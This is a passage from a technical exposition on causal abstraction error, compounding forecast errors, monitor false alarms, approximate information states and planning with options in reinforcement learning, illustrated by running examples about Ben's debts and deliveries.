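This guarantee is the reverse of Halpern's, since the algorithm finds only real causes but may miss some. The guarantees differ because the two simplifications affect the third condition differently. Dropping "Billy's rock hits" removes a test that Billy's throw would have failed, whereas merging states adds possible runs, so a candidate has to pass more tests.

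Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour tried the method on a simulated car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. In one comparison, two landers drifted to the same position left of the landing pad. One fired its left engine and landed safely, and the other fired its main engine and missed. The algorithm identified firing the main engine as the cause of the failure. It processed 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while a standard logic solver without merging exceeded its 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. But the algorithm omits the condition that a cause contain nothing superfluous, and it finds causes only relative to the recorded runs. If no recorded lander in that position had fired its left engine, the algorithm would have had nothing to compare the failure with.

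*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the approach to systems that involve chance. In its worked example, no state in the merged model qualifies as a cause. The algorithm therefore treats the model as too coarse, splits one merged state into three, and tests each as a candidate cause.

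## Estimating how errors grow over a long horizon

Ana wants to predict whether Ben will have €100 to repay her. She forecasts his savings with a daily rule that ignores the takings at his market stall, and she feeds each day's forecast back into the rule to get the next. Three kinds of error can spoil her prediction:

- One-step error: the rule itself may be wrong. If half of any surplus savings really carries over to the next day and Ana's rule carries over 60%, a surplus of €10 puts her forecast out by €1. More data would correct this.
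- Closure error: days with the same savings can have different takings, and these lead to different savings the next day. Even the best rule that uses only savings will miss this, however much data Ana has.
- Misclassification: V depends on events, such as Ben having €100 on Friday. A forecast of €99.95 is excellent if he really has €100.05, but it gets the event wrong.

*CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) defines closure error using fibres, where a fibre is the set of all detailed states that share a coarse state. Each detailed state in the fibre leads to a coarse state, and the closure error is the radius of the smallest ball that contains these results. The centre of the ball is the best possible coarse prediction. For example, if Ben's takings stay within €10 of their average, and we ignore any other luck in his savings, then savings that are €Y above their usual level today will be between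 0.5Y − 10 and 0.5Y + 10 euros above it tomorrow. The best prediction is 0.5Y and the closure error is €10.

Li and colleagues also show that the closure error is at most κd, where d is how widely the omitted details vary within a fibre and κ is how strongly they affect the next coarse state. Here κ is 1 and d is €20, so the bound is €20, twice the actual error. The formula is still useful because it shows that a modeller can safely omit details when κd is small, even if κ or d alone is large.

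### How far a model is from exact

When an abstraction isn't exact, we can measure its error for each intervention i:

e(i) = D( τ( P( · | do(i) ) ), Q( · | do(ω(i)) ) ).

D is a distance between distributions. A common choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

The closing-balance model was exact for four interventions but failed when do(R = 0) was added. If ω maps do(R = 0) to doing nothing, the coarse model gives Ana a 0.8 probability of having her money, when the true probability is 0.5. The worst-case error is therefore 0.3, and the average error is 0.06 if the five interventions are weighted equally. The average changes with how often each intervention occurs, so anyone who quotes it should also report those frequencies.

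Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) use an average of this kind, which they call the causal abstraction error, in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. Their version also disturbs the variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that these have no influence on the rest. They compared it with more than thirty other measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a 6502 computer chip. Each system had a coarse model known to be valid and some deliberately broken versions.

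In six further tests, the broken model matched the valid one under ordinary observation, and only the causal abstraction error detected all six failures. In one test, two omitted variables could switch on the output by a hidden route, but only if exactly one of them was on. Measures that did not disturb those variables missed the failure. This is good evidence for disturbing omitted variables when checking a model, although only two of the main systems had any to disturb. Doing so would not help with the promise about Ana's diary, because Ben's reading it has no influence on anything else.

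About 30 random interventions were usually enough to tell a broken model from a valid one, but rare failures take more to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this on small neural networks that rank a list of numbers, using a coarse model that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. If a model fails on a fraction p of interventions, about 3/p interventions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that is 3,000 interventions, and a test with 30 would miss the problem 97% of the time.

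A model can also become less accurate because the world changes. If fewer people use Ben's stairs and Ana's chance of finding the notes drops from 0.5 to 0.2, she ends up with her money 68% of the time when nobody intervenes. The closing-balance model still predicts 80%. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call the distribution of chance events the environment. They look for the abstraction map with the smallest worst-case error over all environments within some distance of the observed one. Their method covers linear maps, and they prove that the worst-case squared error is at most the average over interventions of

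(r_h + ‖Z‖ + r_ℓ‖τ‖)².

‖Z‖ is the misfit in the observed environment, r_ℓ and r_h limit how far the detailed and coarse environments can shift, and ‖τ‖ is the largest factor by which the map can magnify a shift. With a misfit of 1, shifts of up to 0.5 in each environment, and a map that at most doubles a shift, the squared error could rise from 1 to 6.25.

In linear simulations, the robust maps did slightly worse than maps fitted without regard to robustness when the data was undisturbed, but better once enough of it was corrupted. On fully corrupted images of coloured digits, the ordinary method had an average error of 22,201 and the robust one 215. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 320 and 297, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The distance calculated from the theory was too large for the digits, where using a third of it reduced the error from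 215 to 48.

### The rollout bound

Let e_t be the distance between the predicted and true coarse states after t steps. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct starting point, including closure error. Let L be the model's sensitivity, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting points. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε:

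e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε.

If the model starts from the true state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After T steps it is at most

ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or Tε if L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

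When L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. When L is above 1, halving the one-step error extends the model's useful horizon only slightly, by about seven steps at L = 1.1.

Suppose the rule in Ana's forecast is right, so ε is just the closure error of €10. With L = 0.5, the limit is 10/(1 − 0.5) = €20. Her forecast would approach this error if takings were €10 above average every day. This worst case requires all the errors to have the same sign. If takings alternate between €10 above and €10 below average, her forecast is eventually off by only €6.67.

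*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a version of this bound for probabilistic models and a fixed sequence of actions. L can be the sensitivity of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller, provided that the model's one-step error is small everywhere. This condition matters because a forecast may reach states that never occur in the data, where nobody has checked the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound suggests a trade-off, in which making the learned model less sensitive slows the growth of errors but may make each step less accurate.

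A causal graph can give a finer estimate than a single L. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) weights the error in each local mechanism by that mechanism's total effect on the quantity of interest. If every mechanism has a squared error of at most η, the final squared error is at most η times the square of the summed total effects, as long as the graph has no missing arrows. In a chain of identical time steps, the total effects are 1, L, L² and so on, which gives the rollout bound again. In a real system, most effects may be much smaller than the largest, and the finer estimate accounts for this.

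Li and colleagues' experiments show that one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy over a long forecast. They trained two neural networks to simulate air flow around a planet in three-hour steps. After one step, the convolutional network had a normalised error of 0.012 and the spherical Fourier network had 0.025. After 1,000 steps, or about four months, their errors were 65.7 and 5.0 respectively. A forecast built from only three large-scale quantities had a larger error than either network after one step (0.11), but a smaller one after 1,000 (1.1). These quantities are exactly closed, meaning that the rest of the flow doesn't affect them.

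Li and colleagues then used separate forecasts of such quantities to correct the detailed simulations as they ran. This reduced the Fourier network's error after 1,000 steps from 5.0 to 1.7. Adding more quantities didn't always help. In a model of a spreading population, where closure is only approximate, going from 16 to 32 spatial frequencies made the corrected simulation worse, though it would have improved the simulation if the forecasts of those frequencies had been perfect.

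### Stable systems with a learned policy

The bound for a fixed sequence of actions can fail badly when actions respond to the state. Suppose a deviation halves each day if nobody reacts to it, so L = 0.5. If a controller reacts by adding 0.6 times the deviation, the factor becomes 1.1 and the deviation grows.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when a learner with a smooth, deterministic policy copies an expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's way of acting would destabilise the other system, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but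 wouldn't copy either expert.

In the simulations, an ordinary imitator's errors kept accumulating. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and the random controller eventually did better than the learned policies. Imitators that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than those that chose each action separately. The theorem also doesn't apply if the demonstrations are varied enough to show how the expert recovers from deviations. But if the system is unstable without the expert, exponential error growth can be unavoidable for any learner that uses only demonstrations.

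A low sensitivity measured with nobody reacting is therefore not enough to justify a long forecast. The modeller has to measure the sensitivity again under the policy that will be used.

### Errors across a chain of models

People often coarsen a model more than once, for example from days to weeks and then from weeks to months. Méloux and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from each step. If the weekly model has an error of 0.02 relative to the daily one, and the monthly model has an error of 0.03 relative to the weekly one, the monthly model's error relative to the daily one is at most 0.05.

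The proof starts from the triangle inequality, which bounds the distance from the daily to the monthly model by the sum of the daily-to-weekly and weekly-to-monthly distances. It also uses the fact that applying the same map to two distributions can't increase the total variation between them. Merging weeks into months therefore can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, even though a time step can push two nearby balances further apart in euros.

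The result assumes that the models are tested on compatible interventions. When the interventions used to test the monthly model are translated to the weekly and daily levels, they must occur as often as they did in the tests at those levels. Suppose the weekly model is completely wrong about interventions in the last week of the year and right about all others. Its error is about 0.02 if the tests are spread evenly over 52 weeks. But if the monthly model agrees perfectly with the weekly one and is used only to study Christmas bonuses paid in that last week, the combined error is 1, not 0.02.

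One way to guarantee compatibility is to choose interventions uniformly at every level and use maps whose fibres are all the same size. Ana's ledger doesn't meet this condition, since one of its fibres contains two histories and the other only one. A modeller can avoid the assumption by using worst-case errors instead of averages. Worst-case errors add up in the same way as long as the tests at each level include every intervention that the chain will use.

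The linear growth of error across levels doesn't limit its growth over time. If the tests compare predictions 50 steps ahead, the error between the daily and weekly models may already be very large before the monthly model adds a small further error.

### Why "never" is harder than "now"

In a contracting system, errors shrink over time. At L = 0.9, only about 0.5% of an error remains after 50 steps, so a forecast of the end state can be good even if the model was wrong about earlier states. But a record of whether any breach has occurred is permanent, so any mistaken entry stays in it.

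Suppose a monitor checks each step for a breach and gets it wrong with probability 0.001, independently each time. If no breach occurs in T steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^T.

If a monitor checks every step and each check independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. To keep that chance to 5% over 1,000 steps, the monitor could be wrong only about once in 20,000 checks.

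Errors in a record of whether Ben owes Ana a delivery today don't last, because a new promise or delivery resets the record every other day on average. If the record-keeper mislabels one day in 1,000, the status is wrong on at most about 0.2% of days, however long the record runs. But at the same error rate, a verdict on whether Ben has ever broken a promise becomes steadily less reliable as the record gets longer.

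Most of the mistakes affect people who did nothing wrong. If a debtor does commit a breach, a monitor that checks 1,000 steps will almost certainly report one, either by catching the real breach or by raising a false alarm at another step. Suppose one debtor in ten commits a single breach in that time. The monitor will flag nearly all of these debtors and 63% of the others, so only 15% of the people it flags will have committed a breach.

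All of this assumes that the errors are independent. The same average rate of 0.001 could affect every history once if the errors never occur together, or as few as one history in 1,000 if they all occur in a few histories, perhaps because one bank's dates are in the wrong format. We therefore can't tell much about a process value from the average error rate per step unless we also know how the errors cluster.

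A similar formula limits the error for any value. Suppose that, after any past, the model's distribution for the next event is within p of the true one in total variation. We can then pair the model's histories with real ones so that they match at each step with probability at least 1 − p. Whole histories match with probability at least (1 − p)^T, and the expected value of any V between 0 and 1 is out by at most

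1 − (1 − p)^T.

This covers promises, fair procedures and everything else V might depend on, but it is useless for a deterministic model of a continuous quantity. If Ben has exactly €100 and the model predicts €99.99, the total variation is 1, the same as if it had predicted €0.

### Sums, averages, worst moments and deadlines

For a value that depends on amounts, the rollout bound limits the error at each moment, and how these limits combine depends on the value. The table uses 50 steps and ε = 0.01.

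| Value | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the last moment | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| Sum of all levels | 4.1 | 12.8 | 123 |
| Average level | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Worst level | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

A sum accumulates errors even when the system contracts. At L = 1, the error bound at each moment grows in proportion to time, so the error bound for the sum grows with the square of T. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning describes this quadratic growth as a major problem for learned models.

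One remedy is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) trains a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead. Each predictor takes the true starting state and the whole list of planned actions. For a sum over H steps, this reduces the main term of the error bound from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1, or from 1,225 to 49 when H is 50. Both bounds also have a second term, quadratic in H, whose coefficient shrinks as training data grows. The multi-step model was more accurate than the one-step model in a simulated lunar lander.

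An average is less sensitive to errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. Li and colleagues simulated ten years of global climate in six-hour steps, correcting an existing neural network with forecasts of regional moisture. The corrections reduced the error in the ten-year average by 67%, but the error at individual moments by only 16%. Replacing the forecasts with their monthly or quarterly averages changed the result little, while annual averages made it worse. So for the ten-year average, the forecasting model could be much coarser in time than the simulation, as long as it captured seasonal changes.

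Errors that cancel in an average can still distort an estimate of the worst moment. Suppose a patient's discomfort is constant throughout a procedure, and each of 50 readings has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the readings is typically off by about 0.014, but the highest reading is typically too high by about 0.22, because it is the one with the largest upward error. Taking more readings reduces the error in the average but tends to increase the error in the peak.

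The climate simulations had a similar problem with extremes. Over South Asia in summer, slow swings in atmospheric moisture passed a high threshold 5% of the time in the reference data. In an uncorrected network's simulation, they passed it 31% of the time, although its ten-year global averages were fairly accurate. The corrections reduced this to 6%. Someone who cared about floods would have good reason to reject the uncorrected model, even if its averages were good enough for other purposes.

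A deadline makes V depend on one date, so errors after that date don't matter. If Ana forecasts on Monday whether Ben will have €100 on Friday, errors have only a few days to grow. But V jumps from 0 to 1 at €100, so even a tiny error in euros can make her predict V wrongly. How often this happens depends on how often Ben's savings are close to €100. If they are equally likely to be anywhere from €50 to €150, a forecast that is off by at most €0.10 will be wrong about V at most 0.2% of the time. If the forecast can be off by up to €11.60, that limit rises to about 23%.

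Timing errors can also change the verdict, for example when a weekly model treats a Friday payment and a Saturday payment as the same. To judge whether a deadline was met, a modeller therefore needs the error rate for the event itself, measured on cases close to the deadline.

### Choosing with an approximate information state

An approximate information state meets the two conditions for an exact one only roughly: it predicts the next reward to within ε, and the distribution of its own next value to within δ. Sinha and Mahajan report that, compared with the best policy that uses the whole past, planning with it loses at most

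2/(1 − γ) × [ ε + γ δ ρ(W) ].

Here γ is again the discount factor, W is the best expected total under the approximate model, and ρ(W) measures how much W differs between summaries. If δ is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, ρ(W) is half the gap between the highest and lowest values of W.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and both errors are 0.01. With γ = 0.9, totals can't exceed 10 and ρ(W) is at most 5, so the loss is at most 20 × 0.055 = 1.1. With γ = 0.99, totals can't exceed 100 and ρ(W) is at most 50, so the limit on the loss is 101, which is more than the agent could lose. Making the effective horizon ten times longer makes the limit about a hundred times larger, the same quadratic growth as for sums.

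This is a worst-case bound, and the real loss can be far smaller. In the version of Ben's promises where he loses a point on each day that ends with a promise outstanding, a summary that omits whether he owes anything would put his expected loss at 0.45 points a day, when it is really 0.7 or 0.2, depending on whether he does. That makes ε = 0.25 and δ = 0, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 5 points. But Ben's actions in that example are random, so the summary can't make any decision worse, and the true loss from using it is 0.

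The two errors are also useful as training targets. In experiments, Sinha and Mahajan trained learning algorithms to reduce ε and δ as well as to increase rewards. This significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated simulated grid worlds. It made no measurable difference for another kind of algorithm, which can see the true state of the environment during training.

Discounting makes the bound a poor guide to late breaches. With γ = 0.99, a penalty on day 1,000 counts for about 0.004% of the same penalty on day 1. A summary could drop all information about promises after the first two years and still look almost perfect. Sinha and Mahajan mention versions of the result for a fixed number of steps. These need no discounting, so they suit someone who cares as much about the last promise as the first.

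## Planning with macro-actions when the manner of execution matters

Ben has promised to deliver a parcel to a customer in the next town within six hours. He plans by choosing between driving his van and asking a neighbour for a lift, and settles the details on the way. Treating each journey as a single step makes planning easier, but the plan may then leave out how the journey goes.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a course of action an option. An option has three parts:

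- a start set, which lists the states in which the agent may begin it;
- an internal policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state along the way;
- a stopping rule, β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state the option reaches.

With an option for opening a door, an agent might start wherever there is a door, reach for the handle and turn it, and stop when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

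In the simplest version, π and β depend only on the current state, so an option can't be set to end after ten minutes. To allow time limits, Sutton and colleagues let both depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Neither can depend on a promise that Ben made before then, unless the state includes a record of it.

### The model a planner uses

Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and stops in s′. If γ is the discount factor and W(s′) is the best expected total from s′ onwards, the agent's total is

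r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k W(s′).

The rewards, the duration and the end state may all be random. Averaging over them gives the two quantities that a planner needs:

R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k ]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γ^k Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps).

R is the expected discounted reward during the option. P combines the chance of ending in s′ with the delay in getting there, so its values add up to less than 1. The planner then solves

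W(s) = max over o of [ R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) W(s′) ].

A semi-Markov decision process is a decision model in which one action may take a variable number of time steps. Sutton and colleagues prove that any fixed set of options (macro-actions) produces one, provided the underlying state contains everything relevant to what happens next and the agent runs each option to completion.

Planning with options can be much faster than planning with single moves. In one example, an agent plans a route through four connected rooms divided into cells. With single moves, each round of calculation extended the correct values by one cell. With options for walking to a room's exits, two rounds extended them to all four rooms.

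For Ben's journey, the planner's model contains the following.

| Fact about the journey | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| The parcel reaches the customer | The discounted chance, if the end state includes it |
| Ben pays for petrol | The expected cost, as part of R |
| The journey takes six hours | Only the effect on the discount |
| Ben phones the customer after leaving instead of before | Nothing |
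| Ben drives through a red light | Nothing, unless a step's reward or the end state includes it |

Even a fact that affects the reward is recorded only as part of an average. A journey with a guaranteed €1 toll has the same expected cost as one with a 1% chance of a €100 fine, but Ben can be convicted of an offence only on the second.

People who learn these models from experience usually discard the same information. Sutton and colleagues describe a method that runs an option many times and records the end state, reward and duration, "ignoring what happens along the way". *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same three items as the record of a completed option.

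### A delivery with a deadline

The van always takes five hours. If Ben asks for a lift, he has an even chance that a neighbour takes him at once and he arrives after one hour. Otherwise he waits an hour, catches a slow bus and arrives nine hours after he started. Both options take five hours on average, but the van meets the six-hour deadline every time, while asking for a lift meets it only half the time.

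Abel, Winder and colleagues, in *The Expected-Length Model of Options*, proposed storing only an option's average duration and the probabilities of its end states. This needs much less data than estimating the probability of every possible duration. With γ = 0.9 per hour, their model gives both of Ben's options the same discounted chance of arrival, 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

The full model does distinguish them. It gives 0.59 for the van and

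(0.9 + 0.9⁹)/2 = 0.64

for the lift. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, the planner chooses the lift, which breaks the promise half the time. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the lift's advantage is

(γ + γ⁹)/2 − γ⁵ = γ(1 − γ⁴)²/2,

which is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. Discounting favours the more variable of two options with the same average duration, since an early arrival gains more than an equally late one loses.

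Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their model "throws away information". They prove that it stays close to the full model when the agent is trying to reach a goal, and the bound is tightest for options that run long and vary little in duration. The proof assumes that an option has some chance of stopping in every state, which isn't true of the van or the lift. In four simulated environments, their model performed about as well as the full one and sometimes learned faster. Their model is a reasonable choice for an agent that only wants to reach its goal soon, but neither model suits an agent with a deadline.

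A planner could instead keep the whole joint distribution of end state and duration, which is how *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) writes the model. Adding up the probabilities of arriving in six hours or less then gives 1 for the van and 0.5 for the lift. This solves the timing problem if the planner also knows how long ago Ben made the promise, but the distribution doesn't include whether he drove through a red light.

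### Carrying the evaluative state through the option

A more general remedy is to include the evaluative state, q, in the option's model, so that the model maps each starting pair (s, q) to a distribution over ending pairs (s′, q′). For the delivery, q is the number of hours left before the deadline. When the parcel arrives or the deadline passes, q becomes "kept" or "broken".

| Option | Hours left at the start | Chance of keeping the promise | Discounted weight on "kept" | Discounted weight on "broken" |
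|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 6 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Lift | 6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Van | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Lift | 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

If Ben is rewarded only for arriving on time, he now chooses the van when he has six hours left, but with three hours left he should ask for a lift, because the van is certain to be late. The model therefore needs q at the start of the option as well as at the end.

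Discounting can still give the wrong ranking. Suppose a third option always takes exactly six hours, and a fourth takes one hour with probability 0.6 and nine hours with probability 0.4. Their discounted weights on "kept" are 0.53 and 0.54, so the planner prefers the fourth option, which has a 60% chance of keeping the promise, to the third, which is certain to keep it. Someone who cares only about whether Ben keeps his word should use the undiscounted probabilities.

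*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) describes options that stop whenever the state of a reward machine changes. The planner then decides again after every event that matters to V, such as a delivery or a breach. The hours left should be part of s rather than the machine's state, because they change every hour and would stop every option within an hour. The machine should track only "outstanding", "kept" and "broken".

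### Constraints and separate costs

A planner can keep a separate expected total for breaches and limit it, instead of adding a penalty to the reward. The right penalty depends on the size of the other rewards. In the delivery example, the lift's advantage is about 0.053 and taking it breaks the promise half the time, so an undiscounted penalty has to exceed about 0.11 to make Ben choose the van. If the delivery becomes ten times as valuable, the penalty has to be ten times as large, but a separate limit can stay the same.

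But a limit on the average number of breaches permits some deliberate ones. If Ben may break up to 0.1 promises per delivery on average, he can ask for a lift one time in five and drive the other four. Someone who thinks each customer is owed a punctual delivery would want the limit to be zero.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the chance that an entire option runs without a breach. They start from a rule that gives the probability, p(s, a), that a single action is safe. The safety of an option, S(s, o), is the expected product of these probabilities over all its steps, and it satisfies

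S(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) S(s′, o) ) ].

Only the current step's safety counts if the option stops at s′, but if the option continues, that safety is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. For example, an option with nine steps that are each 99% safe is about 91% safe. The agent can learn S from the steps it observes, without a model of how its actions affect the environment.

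The agent then multiplies its probability of choosing each option by that option's safety and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If Ben was equally likely to take the van or the lift, and safety S is the chance of meeting the deadline, he now takes the van two-thirds of the time. He still breaks his promise on one delivery in six. The method rules out only options with a safety of zero.

Ascari and colleagues tested safety estimates in a simulated city where each option takes the agent to the next intersection. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose, so it had to avoid danger early. An agent that learned the safety estimates during training committed 75% fewer violations than one that checked a single step ahead, and 80% fewer than one trained with a cost constraint. Learning the estimates beforehand reduced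 violations by 98% and 99% compared with the same two agents, but required extra data. On a larger map, the agent that checked one step ahead committed few violations but never learned to reach its goal.

These results are good, but they cover a limited kind of value. The researchers supplied the options and correct safety rules, and the sensors made no errors. A violation meant entering a cell that contained a pedestrian or belonged to a military zone, which depends only on the current state and action. To cover a deadline or a rule about order, p would also have to depend on q.

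### Interrupting an option

An agent can abandon an option before finishing it. After an hour without a lift, Ben can leave the bus stop and drive. If the van still takes five hours from there, he arrives six hours after he started, so he keeps his promise whether or not the neighbour turns up. His discounted chance of arrival also rises to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9⁶ = 0.72, which is higher than with either option on its own.

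Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting an option never lowers the expected reward if the agent switches only when switching has a higher value than continuing, according to the values it has already calculated. In their example, an agent travels between landmarks, and each option heads straight for one landmark. Running every option to the end takes 600 steps. Allowing interruptions reduces this to 474, because the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one. The best possible route takes 425.

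But if the landmarks were checkpoints that Ben had promised to visit, the shorter route would break his promise. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the reward that the agent used to calculate its values. Interruption is safe for a process value only if the calculated values depend on q, which here would record the checkpoints Ben has visited. The agent must also notice a problem while it can still correct it. Once Ben is on the bus, it may be too late to meet the deadline.

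### Restricting the options on offer

A modeller can also remove the options that might break a rule. If every remaining option obeys the rule each time it runs, the planner can't break it, even with a poor model. Some rules, such as "don't deliver before the customer pays", concern the order of options. For these, the start set has to depend on q, so that "deliver" becomes available only after payment. The start set can also allow Ben to ask for a lift when he has at least nine hours left.

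This protection fails if the planner can also choose individual actions, because it can then make the forbidden journey one step at a time. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) notes that adding options to the original actions loses no value, since every original policy remains available. Those policies include any that make the forbidden journey, so adding options doesn't prevent it.

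Removing options can also remove useful plans. For example, a fixed ban on lifts would rule out waiting an hour and then driving, which is faster on average and always on time. A modeller who wants to keep that plan could offer it as a single option and remove the version that ends on the bus.

### What the guarantees cover

Several papers prove that planning with options and a simplified state loses little value, where value means the expected total of a given step-by-step reward. The proofs bound the error in different parts of the calculation.

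Abel and colleagues divide the states into groups, such as the rooms of a house, and consider options that start in one group and stop on leaving it. They give four conditions under which some policy built from these options earns nearly as much reward as the best policy. In a simulated four-room house, a learning algorithm given one suitable option per room found a nearly optimal policy from few samples, but with randomly chosen options it did not find one even with a million samples.

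One of the four conditions directly concerns timing: each group must contain an option whose chance of stopping in each state after each number of steps is close to that of the best option. If these chances differ by at most 0.01, the chance of reaching the customer within six steps differs by at most 0.06. This does not ensure that Ben keeps his promise, because "best" means best for the given reward. If the reward favours asking for a lift, the condition favours options that resemble the lift, including its late arrivals. The guarantee is also only that a good policy is available, so the same options may allow much worse ones.

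Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, look for a simplified state that preserves which options are available and where each will end. They prove that this is exactly what a planner needs to simulate the sequence of states at which options start and stop. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had eight options for moving through a maze. The learned state mainly kept the robot's position and body orientation, and dropped its joint positions. That makes sense for navigating the maze, but the simplified state could not be used to check a rule about how the robot places its legs.

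Their rewards consist of each option's accumulated reward or cost plus a bonus for reaching a goal. They also claim that the simplified model gives the correct expected value, but this needs a further condition on timing. Suppose Ben's parcel is equally likely to be in either of two depots, one an hour from the customer and the other nine hours away. The simplified model can treat the depots as one state, because delivery from either ends at the customer's door. Their model discounts by the average duration, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour it values an arrival worth 1 at 0.59, when the correct average is 0.64. The claim holds if all the states in a group lead to the same expected duration.

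In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) start with a coarse model and ask whether an agent can carry out its actions. A coarse action is realizable if some option achieves at least the predicted reward and the predicted discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring group of states, within small tolerances. The option must do this from every point where the agent might enter the current group. The entry point matters because an exit may be 11 steps from one entry and 21 from another. With γ = 0.95, the discounted chances of reaching that exit are 0.57 and 0.34, and no single prediction can match both closely. The predictions in their coarse model therefore also depend on which group the agent came from.

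If every coarse action is realizable, there is a bound on how far the total reward can fall below the coarse model's prediction. Proving that the resulting policy is also nearly optimal requires a second condition, that the coarse model never underestimates what is possible. The bound can be very loose. Suppose there are ten groups, the coarse discount factor is 0.9, and each option's reward and its discounted probability of each exit can each fall short by up to 0.02. The total could fall short by up to 40.4, even though rewards between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 20 at this discount rate. Reducing the bound to 1 would require shortfalls of about 0.0005.

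Cipollone and colleagues intend their coarse transitions to describe an option's external behaviour, "regardless of the specific ground paths followed". Suppose one option drives through a red light and another waits, but both have the same expected reward and the same discounted chances of reaching each exit. Both options then realize the coarse action with zero error, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one that waits. The other guarantees give no reason either, because options that differ only in facts absent from the reward and the end state have the same value for every quantity the proofs use.

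A modeller can extend the guarantees to a process value by treating each pair (s, q) as the state and including V in the reward. The theorems then apply to the enlarged problem, as long as the simplified state keeps the distinctions in q that affect V. But all these bounds use discounting, so they are a poor guide to a verdict that comes late, as is the bound for approximate information states.

Rewarding good conduct at every step avoids judging it only at the end, but it can remove one reason for using a coarse model, which is to shorten the planning horizon. Cipollone and colleagues prove that if an option earns the maximum reward at each step, the coarse model can't shorten the horizon by using a lower discount factor than the detailed model. They find that rewards have to be sparse in time for the horizon to be much shorter. A separate constraint on conduct may therefore be better than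 a small reward for every careful step.

### Candour and care

Some values concern how the agent itself acts. Suppose Ben is going to be late and phones the customer to agree on a new time. He could admit that he overslept or falsely claim that the van broke down. Either call would take two minutes and end with the customer agreeing, so a planner that treats "get the customer to agree" as one option models both calls the same way.

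The evaluative state can record that Ben lied, but the model first has to identify the lie when he tells it. A transcript and the facts about the van aren't enough. If the van has broken down without Ben knowing, his excuse is true but he is still being dishonest, so the state has to include what he believes. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* treats the option an agent is following as part of the agent's state, and a model could store the agent's beliefs there too.

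Candour also requires Ben to volunteer some information. If V only penalises lies, he gets a perfect score by never phoning. A better q would include the condition "Ben knows he will be late and hasn't told the customer", which holds from when he realises he will be late until he phones.

Care is a different problem, because adding more memory to q won't capture it. A careful driver and a careless one may make exactly the same journey if nobody steps into the road. They differ in what they would have done if a child had appeared, and this difference can't appear in any record of the journey's states and actions.

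An option's internal policy π does contain the information, since it gives the probability that the driver brakes in situations that never arose on this journey. Sutton and colleagues stress that options needn't be black boxes, because one can examine their policies. A value like care can therefore be a function of π instead of the history. Suppose the careful driver brakes for a child 99% of the time and the careless one 50%, and a child steps out on one journey in 10,000. A record of 1,000 journeys has a 90% chance of containing no such event. But in 20 simulated emergencies, the careful driver has an 82% chance of braking every time, while the careless one has about one chance in a million.

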